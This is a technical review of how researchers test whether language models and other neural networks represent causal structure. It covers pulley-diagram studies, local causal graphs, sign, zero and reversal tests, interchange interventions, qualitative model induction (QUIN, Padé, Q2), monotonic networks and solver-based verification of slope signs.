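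The models received each diagram as code in TikZ, a language for drawing figures, rather than as an image. Robertson and Wolff thought the models were unlikely to have trained on such problems, but acknowledged that they could not rule out earlier exposure. They did not publish the diagrams, to keep them out of future training data.

In the first study, four models estimated the mechanical advantage in 810 diagrams, five times each. The true value ranged from 1 to 5. Robertson and Wolff varied the number of redirecting pulleys, pulley size, rope thickness and ceiling height, none of which affects the answer. They also added parts that were not connected to the system.

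The models were right 23.1% to 26.1% of the time, only slightly above the 20% expected from guessing. Robertson and Wolff used a regression to find out what the models' estimates depended on. A regression estimates the influence of each feature with the others held constant. The last three columns show how many standard deviations an estimate moves when a feature increases by one standard deviation.

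| Model | Exactly right | Number of pulleys | True mechanical advantage | Rope thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.1% | 0.464 | 0.135 | 0.006 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.7% | 0.168 | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 0.398 | −0.040 | −0.003 |
| GPT-4 with vision | 23.1% | 0.203 | −0.049 | −0.015 |

Rope thickness and ceiling height did not significantly influence any model's estimates, which is correct because neither affects mechanical advantage. Robertson and Wolff take this as a sign that the models attended to the right features, but a model that ignored the diagram would produce the same result. The number of pulleys had the largest influence on every model's estimates, even with the true mechanical advantage held constant. The models mostly seem to have counted pulleys, a shortcut that often works because systems with more pulleys tend to have a higher mechanical advantage.

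A redirecting pulley is therefore a better zero test than a thicker rope. People rarely connect rope thickness with mechanical advantage, so a model has no misleading association to overcome when the rope is made thicker. To predict correctly that an extra redirecting pulley makes no difference, it has to track how the rope runs through the system.

The second study paired 30 working systems with jumbled ones that had the same number of pulleys and other parts, placed at random. Asked which system had the greater mechanical advantage, the models answered correctly 80.7% of the time on average. Counting pulleys could not have helped, so they must have used something about the arrangement. But their explanations were often false. GPT-4's explanation for one correct choice was that the working system had more pulleys, when both had three.

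In the third study, the faulty systems looked as if they would work. The rope still ran through connected parts, but pulling it transferred no force to the weight. In the sign calculus, one link in the chain was zero. The study tested only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, because the pinned versions of the other two models were no longer available. Their average accuracy fell to 50.8%, about the level of guessing.

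GPT-4o alone scored 55.3%, slightly better than chance. Robertson and Wolff checked this result by comparing its scores on each pair of diagrams with its scores on the same pair in the opposite order. If GPT-4o could recognise certain working systems, it should have done well on them whichever side they appeared on. The scores in the two orders were not positively correlated, so Robertson and Wolff attribute the small advantage to chance.

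The models probably did not rely on memory to succeed in the second study, since random arrangements of pulley code are unlikely to appear in textbooks. But they could have succeeded without inferring forces, by detecting that the parts were scattered. The third study removed that clue, and the models no longer succeeded. All four models are now old, so the results do not show whether current models would follow the rope correctly. Comparing current models' performance on the two studies would still be a useful test, because the faulty systems in the second study are easier to spot without tracing the force than those in the third.

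## Networks trained on systems with known causes

Robertson and Wolff could not rule out that their language models had been trained on similar pulley problems. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by writing the rules of a small world and training a network on data from it. They then know every dependency and can change any variable. In such worlds, networks that predict well have depended on irrelevant objects, copied the sign of an effect from misleading records, and encoded physical quantities in their internal states without using them.

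### Dependencies that come and go

Two billiard balls affect each other's next position only when they are about to collide. This is an example of context-specific independence, in which one variable affects another only under certain conditions. A causal graph for the whole game has to connect every pair of balls, because any two might collide, so it gives almost no information. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) instead uses local causal graphs, which keep an arrow only if the dependence is active in the neighbourhood of the current state.

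"Apart" and "in contact" are operating regions. A local graph shows which dependencies hold in the current region, but it omits part of what a confluence contains. While a valve is firmly shut, small changes in the pressure or the handle leave the flow at zero, so the graph has no arrow from pressure to flow. When the pressures on both sides are equal, opening the valve has no effect either, but the graph keeps the arrow from opening to flow because the neighbourhood of that state includes slight imbalances, under which the opening does affect the flow. The graph is also the same for forward and backward flow, because its arrows have no signs. It can therefore supply transition tests and some zero tests, but no reversal tests.

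Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, measured how often dependencies between variables switch off in eight simulated robot tasks. They used the simulator's equations to calculate how much a slight change in each variable of the current state changes each variable of the next state. In four tasks, every variable affected every other at some point, while in the other four, 5% to 19% of the possible effects were always zero.

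Many more effects were zero only some of the time. In a task where a robot finger turns an object, almost no effects were zero while the finger was pushing the object, but about half were zero when it lost contact. These patterns usually lasted several steps and then changed abruptly, as expected when a system crosses from one operating region to another.

Pandaram and colleagues then trained an ordinary network to predict the next state. The share of its effects that were zero was orders of magnitude too small, even when they gave the network the correct effects during training and penalised it for deviating from them. But they counted an effect as zero only if it was below one millionth, and a smooth network almost always responds a little. This strict count does not distinguish a response of 0.001, which might be harmless, from one half as large as during contact, which would be a serious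 error. They compared only the zeros, but the simulator also supplies the sign of every effect in every state, so the same data could be used for sign and reversal tests.

### A transformer with links that can close

SPARTAN is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in which each element of the input draws information from the others through attention weights. In SPARTAN, the elements are objects, such as the ball and paddles in the video game Pong. Ordinary attention gives every object some weight, so information can pass between any two. SPARTAN instead opens or closes each link between objects depending on the current state, and no information passes through a closed link.

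Even when the direct link between two objects is closed, one can still affect the other through intermediate objects across several layers of the network. For example, the ball can affect a paddle in the first layer, and that paddle can affect the score in the second. Lei and colleagues therefore count all open paths from one object to another and train the network to use as few as possible while predicting about as accurately as a fully connected network. The local graph has an arrow from one object to another if there is at least one open path between them in that direction.

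The researchers tested SPARTAN on a version of Pong, on a physics simulation called CREATE with balls, ladders, walls and cannons, and on recordings of real traffic. They scored a graph by counting the arrows that differed from those in the true graph, a measure called the structural Hamming distance. The traffic data has no known true graph, so they used human judgements of which vehicles mattered, which they describe as subjective.

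| Network | Pong: prediction error | Pong: wrong arrows | CREATE: prediction error | CREATE: wrong arrows | Traffic: prediction error | Traffic: wrong arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 8.60 | 1.51 | 246.6 | 1.17 | 0.52 | 6.84 |
| Ordinary transformer | 8.83 | 6.37 | 265.5 | 6.29 | 0.51 | 10.6 |
| Network with one fixed graph | 11.36 | 5.42 | 277.4 | 8.77 | – | – |

The ordinary transformer predicted almost as well as SPARTAN, but its causal graphs had several times as many wrong arrows in the two simulated worlds. One of its arrows in Pong ran from the score to the ball. To get a graph from this network, Lei and colleagues had to treat every attention weight above some threshold as an arrow. They chose the threshold whose graph best matched the true one, which requires already knowing the true graph.

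A poor graph does not prove that the network depends on the wrong objects, because later layers may ignore information that arrives with a large attention weight or rely on information that arrives with a small one. Lei and colleagues therefore also removed objects that had no influence on the outcome and measured how much the prediction error changed. The ordinary transformer's error changed much more than SPARTAN's, so the transformer did depend on irrelevant objects. This is a zero test on the network's responses, although removing an object may also change a network's error simply because the resulting scene is unfamiliar.

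In SPARTAN, a missing path is good evidence that one object is not affecting the prediction for another in the current state. An open path is weaker evidence, because a network can use few arrows and still use the wrong ones. Suppose a network must predict the flow through a valve a moment from now, and the flow gauge has always been accurate. Predicting from the valve's opening and the pressure drop takes two arrows, while predicting from the gauge takes one, so a preference for few arrows would favour the wrong graph. Training on data in which someone sometimes sets the gauge would correct this. Lei and colleagues trained on several versions of each simulated world with altered rules, but they do not prove that their method finds the true graph.

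Two of those alterations reversed a direction of movement. In one version of Pong, the left paddle moves away from the ball instead of towards it, and in one version of CREATE, balls go down ladders instead of up. The ball still affects the paddle, so the reversal does not change the correct arrow. Only the predicted movement can show whether a network has taken the new direction into account. After seeing five examples from an altered world, SPARTAN had a lower average prediction error than the other two networks. The error was measured on the networks' numerical encodings of the objects, so it does not show how often the predicted direction was right.

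### When records and interventions disagree

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested the direction of causal effects in worlds where a hidden common cause makes a variable Y tend to fall as a variable X rises, although intervening to raise X raises Y. The same confounding occurs in the plant whose operators open the valve wider when the pressure drop is small.

Xun trained small transformers, with about 26 million parameters, on an endless supply of such artificial worlds. Each prompt contained a few records from one world and a question about what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. Xun posed the question for five values of X and fitted a line through the answers. A clearly rising line counted as right, a clearly falling one as reversed, and the rest as flat.

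In Xun's first experiment, training on more data from interventions did not make models better at predicting the direction of an effect. Xun raised the share of such data from zero to 100% in six steps, while the test prompts contained only ordinary observations. The share of correct signs was 50%, 30%, 20%, 40%, 40% and 40%. The predicted effect grew from 0.169 to 0.384 on average, but it had the wrong sign. The models had learned from interventions that X has a substantial effect and had taken its sign from the records in the prompt.

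This result alone would be weak evidence against the models. Records of X and Y cannot reveal a hidden common cause, and Xun notes that for most pairs of variables in these worlds the observed sign is the correct one. Copying it is then a sensible guess. The more informative experiment put the results of interventions on X into the prompt, so that the model had the evidence it needed. Xun trained a separate model for each kind of prompt and tested all of them on the same 50 worlds:

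| Records in the prompt | Right | Flat | Reversed | Average predicted effect, relative to the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 | −29% |
| four observations and two interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 | −9% |
| four interventions | 41 | 5 | 4 | +42% |

Because the records are noisy, even a perfect reader of the interventions would get some signs wrong. Xun estimated this error rate at 26% for a single set of records and 9% when the answers are averaged over eight sets, as in this table. Four reversals in 50 worlds are therefore no more than chance would produce, but 19 are far more.

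The mixed prompts contained the right answer, but the observations kept the model from using it. When Xun deleted the observations from the prompt without retraining, the model got seven of nine worlds right. Doubling the interventions but keeping the observations did not help. In another comparison, with four interventions in every prompt, the model got 31 of 37 worlds right with one observation, 22 with two and 17 with four. Most of the errors with two observations were flat lines, while four observations produced 11 reversals.

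The reversals developed during training. In the run that used only interventional questions and prompts with observations, Xun's measure of the model's advantage in predicting interventions was +0.20 after 2,000 training steps and −0.19 after 20,000. In a run with mixed prompts, the average predicted effect fell from 17% of the true effect to −27% in the later part of training. The training loss did not reveal the reversals, since all six runs in the first experiment ended with similar losses. Someone who tested only the finished model might conclude that it never began to learn the effects of interventions.

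Xun found a flaw in the main comparison by testing the models on other data. The true effect was positive in every training world and in all 50 test worlds, so a model that always predicted an increase would have scored 50 out of 50. Xun converted worlds from CLadder, a set of causal reasoning problems, into the same format. In 27 of them the true effect was negative, and the model trained only on interventions predicted a positive effect in 24 of the 27. The 19 and 29 reversals in the table remain good evidence of copying, since a model that always answered "increase" would not have produced them. The 41 correct answers are much weaker evidence that the model could infer the direction of an effect from interventions.

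Xun therefore retrained the models on worlds with both positive and negative effects. On new worlds, the model given only interventions now predicted 74% of the true effect on average, so it had learned to tell positive effects from negative ones. The model with mixed prompts predicted almost no effect. On CLadder, both models still tended to predict positive effects. A reversal test would have revealed this tendency in the original models.

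A larger model, with 930 million parameters, still reversed the effect in 14 of 44 worlds when prompts mixed observations with interventions, compared with 3 of 50 when they contained only interventions. But with interventions alone, most of its predicted effects were flat, and it got only 14 of the 50 worlds right. Increasing the model's size did not remove the interference from observations, and under this training recipe it made the predicted effects smaller.

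### Planets without gravity

The orbit experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests whether what a network has learned carries over to a new task. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

The network was then trained further on small sets of new data to test how it generalised. Under Newton's laws, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how they move next. A network that relies on these quantities should treat two situations alike if the quantities are similar. This network often made similar predictions when the quantities were very different, and different predictions when they were similar.

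In the best-known part of the study, the researchers trained the network to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The true force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to the true one. A sign test can check whether the force in these formulas weakens as distance increases, as it should. In three of the five, distance does not appear, so changing it has no effect.

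The same study suggests that the network may instead have kept the distinctions that mattered for its training task and lost others, as another network did. That network, trained on moves in the board game Othello, often reconstructed the board incorrectly but in a way that allowed exactly the same next moves. This resembles Forbus's relevance principle, except that the next move counted as relevant, not the position on the board.

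Two replies dispute the conclusion about orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the network received positions. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not calculate an inverse-square force. Liu and colleagues supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

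They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe could recover the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly from the internal states, but the force less well. With only two positions, the result was the opposite:

| Past positions available | How well a probe recovers the force (R²) | How well a probe recovers the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
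| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

An R² of 1 means perfect recovery. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network with a long history learned Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the one with a short history learned Newton's forces. The long-history network predicted more accurately, so choosing the best predictor would have selected the network with the less Newtonian internal states.

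The evidence for Newton is weaker than an R² of 0.999 suggests. Suppose a planet moves along a line from 10 to 12 and the network predicts 13. Its movement per step drops from 2 to 1, so its acceleration is −1, which is 13 − 2 × 12 + 10. For short time steps, the acceleration is roughly this linear combination of the two known positions and the predicted one. A probe could therefore recover the force from any accurate network that keeps those positions in its internal states, even if the network doesn't compute the force before predicting. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions for learned and emergent world models are meant to rule out such trivial cases.

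A sudden push would better distinguish the two networks. A network that calculates forces needs only two positions from after the push to predict the new orbit, but one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would combine points from two different ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in the other reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, that the original test damaged what it was meant to measure, because training a network further changes its internal states. When they repeated the orbit experiment, this extra training made the network discard changing quantities such as speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass. That would explain why so many of the formulas contain only masses. Probes that left the network unchanged did recover the inverse-square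 pattern. Extra training can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. In a simulation of an exploding star, it gave accurate values for the energy even though the original network had not learned to predict the explosion well.

The original test's result is directly relevant to someone who plans to retrain an orbit network for a new task and needs to know how it will generalise from a few examples. The two replies instead concern what the network contains before retraining. Both replies rely on probes, so they show that information about forces is present, but not that the network uses it to predict orbits.

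*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) finds that networks without built-in structure often fail when an intervention changes a physical parameter of the system. Networks with a framework for energy and friction transferred to the changed systems, but people had to build that framework in.

### Comparing a network with a simpler causal model

Researchers can test whether a network uses a quantity by changing that quantity inside the network and watching the output. Causal abstraction makes this systematic by comparing the network with a simpler causal model. Researchers pick a variable in the simpler model and a place in the network that might represent it. They run the network on two inputs, copy the internal state at that place from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. They then make the corresponding swap in the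 simpler model. If the two outputs agree for many pairs of inputs, the network's internal steps match the simpler model's, at least for that variable.

A sign model of the valve could serve as the simpler model. Suppose a network predicts the flow through the valve from the pressure on each side and the valve's opening. The sign model has one intermediate variable, the sign of the pressure difference, which determines both the direction of the flow and the effect of opening the valve further.

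In the first run, the pressure is 5 on the left and 2 on the right. The flow is the opening times the pressure difference, so it rises from 6 to 9 when the opening grows from 2 to 3. The table shows what should happen when we replace the internal state for the pressure difference with one from a second run. It also shows what would happen in a network that represents only the size of the difference.

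| Pressures in the second run (left, right) | Sign of the difference | Flow after the swap, as the opening grows from 2 to 3 | The same, if the network represents only the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 | plus | 8 → 12 | 8 → 12 |
| 3, 3 | zero | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 1, 4 | minus | −6 → −9 | 6 → 9 |

These are the sign, zero and reversal tests, applied to an internal state instead of an input. The sign model needs only the direction from each row, so the test would also work for a valve whose exact law nobody knows. The model's input must specify which pressure is higher, because both pressures are positive and their signs alone don't determine the sign of the difference. Where a sign model gives a question mark, it makes no prediction that a swap could contradict.

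A network might fail this test and still give the right answer for every valve. It could multiply each pressure by the opening and then subtract one product from the other, so that no internal state represents the pressure difference. The failure would be evidence that the network doesn't follow the proposed steps, but a different simpler model, with two products, might fit. A network might also pass by luck, because an experimenter who tries thousands of places in a large network may find one that produces the right signs on the pairs tested. The chosen place therefore has to be checked on new pairs.

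It is not clear whether anyone has used a sign model in this way. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, do something close with a physical law. They test whether a transformer that predicts radar signals from recordings of people moving uses the Doppler law, f = 2v/λ, where f is the shift in frequency, v the speed towards or away from the radar and λ the wavelength. Neither f nor v appears in the data. They also examine where in the network the law holds and over what range. The shift has the same sign as v and is zero when v is zero, so sign, zero and reversal tests would follow from this law.

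### Readable but unused

Swaps of this kind have shown that a probe can read a quantity from a network's internal states even when the network doesn't use that quantity in its predictions. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum from its angle and speed. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy perfectly from the internal states. They then replaced the energy component of those states with its value from another run. The predicted next state changed no more than when they altered a random component of the same size.

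The network does not need the energy, because the angle and speed already determine what happens next. To check that the swap could have an effect, Liao and Cao trained another output on the same internal states to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy. The swapped energy had a correlation of 0.97 with this new output, compared with −0.01 with the next state. This confirms that the edit changes the energy information, but not that the original network uses it, since the new output was not part of that network.

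The results were similar for circuits, waves and a much larger network that simulates fluids. Whether a model used the relevant quantity also mattered in practice. In one comparison, a probe recovered the quantity perfectly from every model, so it could not distinguish them. Across the same models, the measure based on swaps had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on unfamiliar data.

The theory of signs suggests that an experimenter using such correlations should calculate the effect separately on each side of any point where it is expected to reverse. At a given angle, more energy means more speed, which raises the pendulum's next angle if it is swinging to the right and lowers it if it is swinging to the left. Even if a network used energy, these two effects could cancel in an average over many states, leaving a correlation near zero. The comparison with random edits makes this less likely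 for Liao and Cao's pendulum.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a network that generates video. The layers where a probe could best read physical information were not the layers where added noise changed the result most. Xun looked for the source of the reversed signs by swapping internal states. Copying states from a run in which zeros replaced the observations restored almost the whole effect if the copied states were at the observation positions in the earlier layers. Xun could not narrow the source down to a few components.

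### Causal direction inside language models

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) compared the internal states of eight language models with their answers to 80 CLadder questions that contradict common knowledge, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The correct answer follows from the description rather than from real-world facts. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and all dated from 2024 or earlier.

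The models answered 35% to 53% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, about as often as guessing. A linear probe on their internal states recovered the correct answer at least 96.9% of the time, although Ding and Zhang had trained it only on questions that agree with common knowledge. They conclude that the models represent the causal direction but fail to express it in their answers.

One model with 7 billion parameters got 26% right when asked whether one thing caused another, but 99% when asked to choose between two arrows pointing in opposite directions. A yes/no score can therefore greatly understate what a model can infer from a text, and low scores on other causal benchmarks may do the same.

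Ding and Zhang also tested whether the models use the direction that the probe reads. A model's next-word probabilities normally differ between a question and its causally reversed version. Removing the probed direction from the internal states of the 7-billion-parameter model eliminated 96% of this difference, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But moving the state along the probed direction did not reliably change the yes/no answers. Copying the entire internal state from a similar question that agreed with common knowledge corrected 57% of the wrong answers, but this is limited evidence because a complete state from late in the network may just carry over the other question's answer.

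A more basic problem is that the probe could score well by detecting how a question is worded. Ding and Zhang trained it on pairs of questions such as "does A cause B?" and "does B cause A?", and they acknowledge that the correct answer was partly tied to the form of the question. The study also mixes ordering tests with sign tests, because some of its examples instead replace "causes" with "prevents", which changes the sign of an effect but not which variable is the cause.

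Ding and Zhang therefore wrote more carefully controlled questions, which separate a direct cause from a common cause and from mere correlation. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the probe and the model's own answers were both always right on these questions. This stricter test supports the claim that causal direction can be read from the model's internal states, but it shows no gap between those states and the answers. When they left two types of question out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8%, while the model still answered every question correctly.

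A test using the valve could separate the two explanations. Every prompt would ask "does opening the valve further increase the flow to the right?", and only the two pressures given before the question would change. The correct answer would be yes when the pressure is higher on the left and no otherwise. Since the question stays the same, a probe could not succeed by recognising its form. Swapping internal states between these prompts would show whether the model uses the pressure difference to reach its answer.

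## Systems that combine qualitative models with learned ones

To test whether a network uses the pressure difference across a valve, the tester has to know that this difference determines the sign of the effect of opening the valve. In the tests described so far, that knowledge came from a person, a simulator or published studies. Programs can also learn qualitative models from numerical data, force a learned function to obey one, or have a language model write one from a text. In such systems the network may produce only part of the answer, so a good test result may not be due to the network alone.

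### Learning signs from numerical examples

QUIN, short for "qualitative induction", is a program that searches a table of measurements for regions in which one variable consistently rises or falls with others. Bratko and Šuc (2003), in *Qualitative Data Mining and Its Applications*, illustrate it with data from the function Z = X² − Y². Without the formula, QUIN finds four regions:

| | Y below zero | Y above zero |
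|---|---|---|
| X below zero | Z falls with X and rises with Y | Z falls with X and falls with Y |
| X above zero | Z rises with X and rises with Y | Z rises with X and falls with Y |

The program stores these regions in a qualitative tree. Each branching point compares one variable with a threshold, as in an ordinary decision tree, but each leaf contains signs instead of a predicted number.

QUIN chooses the thresholds by comparing pairs of examples. In the valve data, for example, the wider opening has the higher flow in a pair measured at a pressure drop of 3 and the lower flow in a pair measured at −3. No single sign for the opening fits both pairs, but a split at zero pressure drop puts them in different regions. QUIN tries effectively every threshold on every variable. It favors splits whose signs contradict few pairs and give definite predictions for many, as long as the tree stays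 reasonably simple.

Bratko and Šuc also used QUIN to describe how people control a simulated crane, whose trolley had to carry a hanging load from position 0 to position 60 without leaving it swinging. QUIN worked only from records of what the operators did, since people find it hard to describe such skills. For one cautious operator, QUIN found that the trolley's speed rose with its position up to 20.7 and then fell until about 60, where the speed depended on the angle of the rope. A bolder operator, who finished 20% to 30% faster, adjusted the speed to the swing from the start.

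Padé, a later set of methods from the same university, estimates how steeply the output changes with a chosen input at each data point and keeps only the sign. An ordinary learning program then learns which conditions go with each sign. *Learning Predictive Qualitative Models with Padé* (Žabkar, Možina and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the goal with y = x₁·x₂, where the model should show how the effect of x₁ depends on the sign of x₂. Such a model contains the expected results of the sign, zero and reversal tests. From measurements of a pendulum, Padé found that the period always rises with the length of the string, that it does not depend on the mass, and that the effect of the starting angle changes sign at zero.

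Estimating the slope is the difficult step, because measured examples rarely differ in only one variable. The most practical version of Padé takes about 30 examples from a narrow tube that runs through the point in the direction of the chosen input, and fits a straight line to them, giving more weight to examples closer to the point. If the slope is not statistically significant at a level the user chooses, Padé labels the effect "steady". Like the "no significant effect" labels in EconCausal, this label can also mean that the data are too noisy to show an effect.

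With 1,000 examples of y = x₁·x₂, this version got 99% of the signs right, but it got only 53% right for sin(x)·sin(y) because the tube was long enough to cover several of the function's waves. In *Learning Qualitative Models from Numerical Data*, Žabkar, Možina and colleagues describe another difficulty, using the function x³ − y. At x = 5, raising x by 1 adds 91 to the output, while raising y by 1 subtracts only 1, so small differences in x can hide the effect of y. One version of Padé got just over 70% of the signs for y right. A decision tree trained on those signs still reached 95% to 100% accuracy, because the wrong signs were scattered at random and the tree treated them as noise.

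### Extracting a qualitative model from a network

The same procedure would be easier to run on a network than on measurements. Žabkar and colleagues point out that ordinary numerical methods for finding slopes need a function that can be evaluated at any point, which a fixed data set does not provide. A trained network is such a function, so we can choose an opening and a pressure drop, widen the opening slightly, and record whether the predicted flow rises, falls or stays the same within a tolerance. After repeating this for thousands of combinations, we can train a decision tree on the results. The tree is a qualitative model of the network, which we can compare with the true qualitative model.

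The next table shows what this procedure should find for the valve's true law and for two of the shortcuts from the earlier example. A is the valve's opening, which is never negative, and P is the pressure drop.

| Formula the network has learned | Effect of A on the predicted flow | Effect of P on the predicted flow, when A is above zero |
|---|---|---|
| A·P | plus if P is positive, zero at P = 0, minus if P is negative | plus |
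| 3A + 2P − 6 | plus everywhere | plus |
| A·\|P\| | plus, except zero at P = 0 | plus if P is positive, minus if P is negative |

An extracted model can reveal errors that a few separate tests would miss. Suppose a network reverses the effect of the opening at a pressure drop of 0.4 instead of zero. It passes a sign test at 3 and a reversal test at −3, but the threshold in the tree extracted from it is visibly wrong.

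The tree ignores scattered wrong signs, which helps when the data are noisy. But when the signs come from a network, each wrong sign is a real feature of the network's predictions, and the tree may leave out a small region of them. The tester should therefore list the points where the tree and the recorded signs disagree. A pressure drop of exactly zero also needs separate attention, because randomly chosen inputs almost never include one.

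Engineers have applied QUIN to a crane controller that they treated as a black box. Bratko and Šuc describe the controller as being in regular industrial use and too complex to understand from its design. QUIN built trees from the controller's behaviour, and these helped to explain the main idea behind it. A simpler controller based on the trees performed as well as the original. The procedure would have been the same if a neural network had been controlling the crane.

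Wotawa and Wotawa (2001) derived qualitative rules from a neural network that forecasts ozone near the ground. A qualitative simulator could use some of the rules directly to produce possible future scenarios. Wieland, Wotawa and Wotawa (2002) returned to the subject in *From Neural Networks to Qualitative Models in Environmental Engineering*. The 2001 work aimed to learn about ozone, especially where no physical model is available. But testing a network requires a trusted model, because without one we cannot tell whether a surprising rule is a discovery or a mistake.

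Two papers from a 2024 workshop come close to parts of this procedure. In one, Ismael Sanz and colleagues trained small networks to predict how a watermark changes the colours in a photograph (in Wolter and Falomir, eds., 2024, *Proceedings of the QR 2024 37th International Workshop on Qualitative Reasoning*). They used networks that can be converted into formulas, but the formula for hue combined a cube, a sine and a hyperbolic tangent, and was hard for a person to interpret. When they gave names to the colours before and after the change, the pattern was obvious: black became grey, dark green became light grey and light blue became white. These names describe what the network does to colours, but not which input causes which change.

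In the same volume, Mert Keser and colleagues extracted the hierarchy of categories that networks trained on images and text appear to use, and found inconsistencies with existing hierarchies. They compared an extracted model with a reference, although the model contains categories instead of causes. It is unclear whether anyone has extracted signs from a network with QUIN or Padé and scored them against a known system.

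### Building the signs into a learned function

A qualitative model can also constrain a numerical one. Q2 ("qualitatively faithful quantitative learning") first uses QUIN to find the signs in each region, then fits a numerical function that obeys them. *Using Qualitative Constraints In Ozone Prediction*, by Žabkar, Vladušič and colleagues, describes the fitting. In each region, the program chooses a few grid points and joins them with straight lines. It sets the points' heights to fit the data as closely as possible, but if the sign is plus, each height has to exceed the one before. For example, if three measurements in a row are 3, 7 and 6, the closest heights that never fall are 3, 6.5 and 6.5.

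Q2 was tested on the function y = x², using 20 random examples between −2 and 2. In the published example, QUIN placed the change from falling to rising at x = −0.01, close to the true value of zero. Over 90 comparisons, Q2's average error was 0.12, compared with 0.32 for locally weighted regression, a standard method that does not constrain where the function rises or falls. The standard method sometimes predicted a fall where the function rises, mostly where examples were sparse. On real ozone measurements from Ljubljana, Q2 was also more accurate than two standard methods, but the difference was not statistically significant.

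Q2 fits each region separately, so its predictions can jump at the borders between regions. Žabkar and colleagues considered several remedies and found none that guarantees both a continuous function and the right signs. For a valve, the border would be at zero pressure drop, which is where the zero test applies.

*Qualitatively Faithful Quantitative Prediction* defines faithfulness as respecting the qualitative trends in the data, but those trends need not be causal. If QUIN receives only the valve openings and flows from the plant whose operators open the valve wider when the pressure drop is small, it will find that the flow falls as the valve opens. Q2 will then impose this wrong sign on every prediction.

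The signs can instead come from a person who knows the physics. *Improving Numerical Prediction with Qualitative Constraints* presents Qfilter, a regression method that makes its predictions agree with qualitative background knowledge. In the plant example, such knowledge prevents the wrong sign but does not recover the right effect. If the two recorded flows, 6 and 3, occur equally often, the closest function that never falls as the valve opens is flat, with a flow of 4.5 at every opening. The program still needs the pressures or an experiment to learn how much the opening affects the flow.

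Monotonic neural networks apply the same idea to networks. Their output can never fall when a chosen input rises. The simplest way to ensure this is to forbid negative weights. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units:

f(x) = v₁·r(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·r(w₂x + b₂),

where r(u) equals u if u is positive and zero otherwise. If w₁ and w₂ are not negative, raising x cannot lower the value inside either bracket. The function r never falls as its input rises, so neither hidden unit's output can fall. If v₁ and v₂ are not negative either, their weighted sum cannot fall. The same argument works layer by layer in deeper networks.

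Non-negative weights are therefore sufficient, but they are not necessary. Both functions in this table have one negative weight, and they differ only in where their hidden units switch on:

| Range of x | Slope of 2·r(x) − r(x − 1) | Slope of 2·r(x − 1) − r(x) |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 2 | −1 |
| above 1 | 1 | 1 |

The function in the middle column never falls, because the unit with the negative weight switches on only after the other unit has begun contributing a larger positive slope. The function in the last column falls between 0 and 1. We cannot distinguish the two functions by the signs of their weights.

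Forbidding negative weights also excludes some correct models. If the hidden units are ReLUs, r(x) = max(0, x), the network's slope never decreases as x rises, because units switch on but never off. The network therefore cannot represent a valve whose flow increases as the handle turns, then stays constant once the valve is fully open. The function r(x) − r(x − 1) has this shape but needs a negative weight. Hidden units whose output levels off avoid the problem.

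A monotonicity constraint is correct for the valve's pressure drop, because the flow never falls when the pressure drop rises, whatever the opening. For the opening, the constraint is correct only where the pressure drop is positive or zero, so a network whose predicted flow can never fall as the valve opens must fail the reversal test. Whoever builds the network therefore needs to know the operating regions first. A monotonic network also might not respond to the chosen input at all, because a flat output never falls.

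A network built to be monotonic in a given input passes every sign test for that input, even before training. Passing confirms that its builders implemented the constraint correctly, but gives no evidence that the network learned the direction from data. Sign tests can show what such a network has learned only for effects that its builders did not impose.

### Proving a sign over a whole region

Without such restrictions, a network's slope may still have the right sign everywhere in a region. Testing points one by one cannot prove this, but a solver can. A solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exist, and here it searches the region for an input where the slope has the wrong sign.

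The search is possible because each hidden unit of the kind above is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs, so its slope is constant. Suppose a small network predicts the flow from the opening A and the pressure drop P as

2·r(A + P − 2) − 3·r(A − P − 1.9),

and we want to prove that the flow never falls as the valve opens, for openings from 0 to 3 and pressure drops from 1 to 4. There are four cases:

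| Hidden units that are on | Slope with respect to A | Does this occur in the region? |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | yes, for example at A = 0, P = 1 |
| only A + P − 2 | 2 | yes, in most of the region |
| both | −1 | yes, close to A = 3, P = 1 |
| only A − P − 1.9 | −3 | no |

The solver finds the third case and returns an input that demonstrates the error. At a pressure drop of 1, the predicted flow falls from 3.8 to 3.7 as the opening grows from 2.9 to 3. The faulty corner takes up 1/1,800 of the region, so a test at 60 random points would miss it about 97% of the time.

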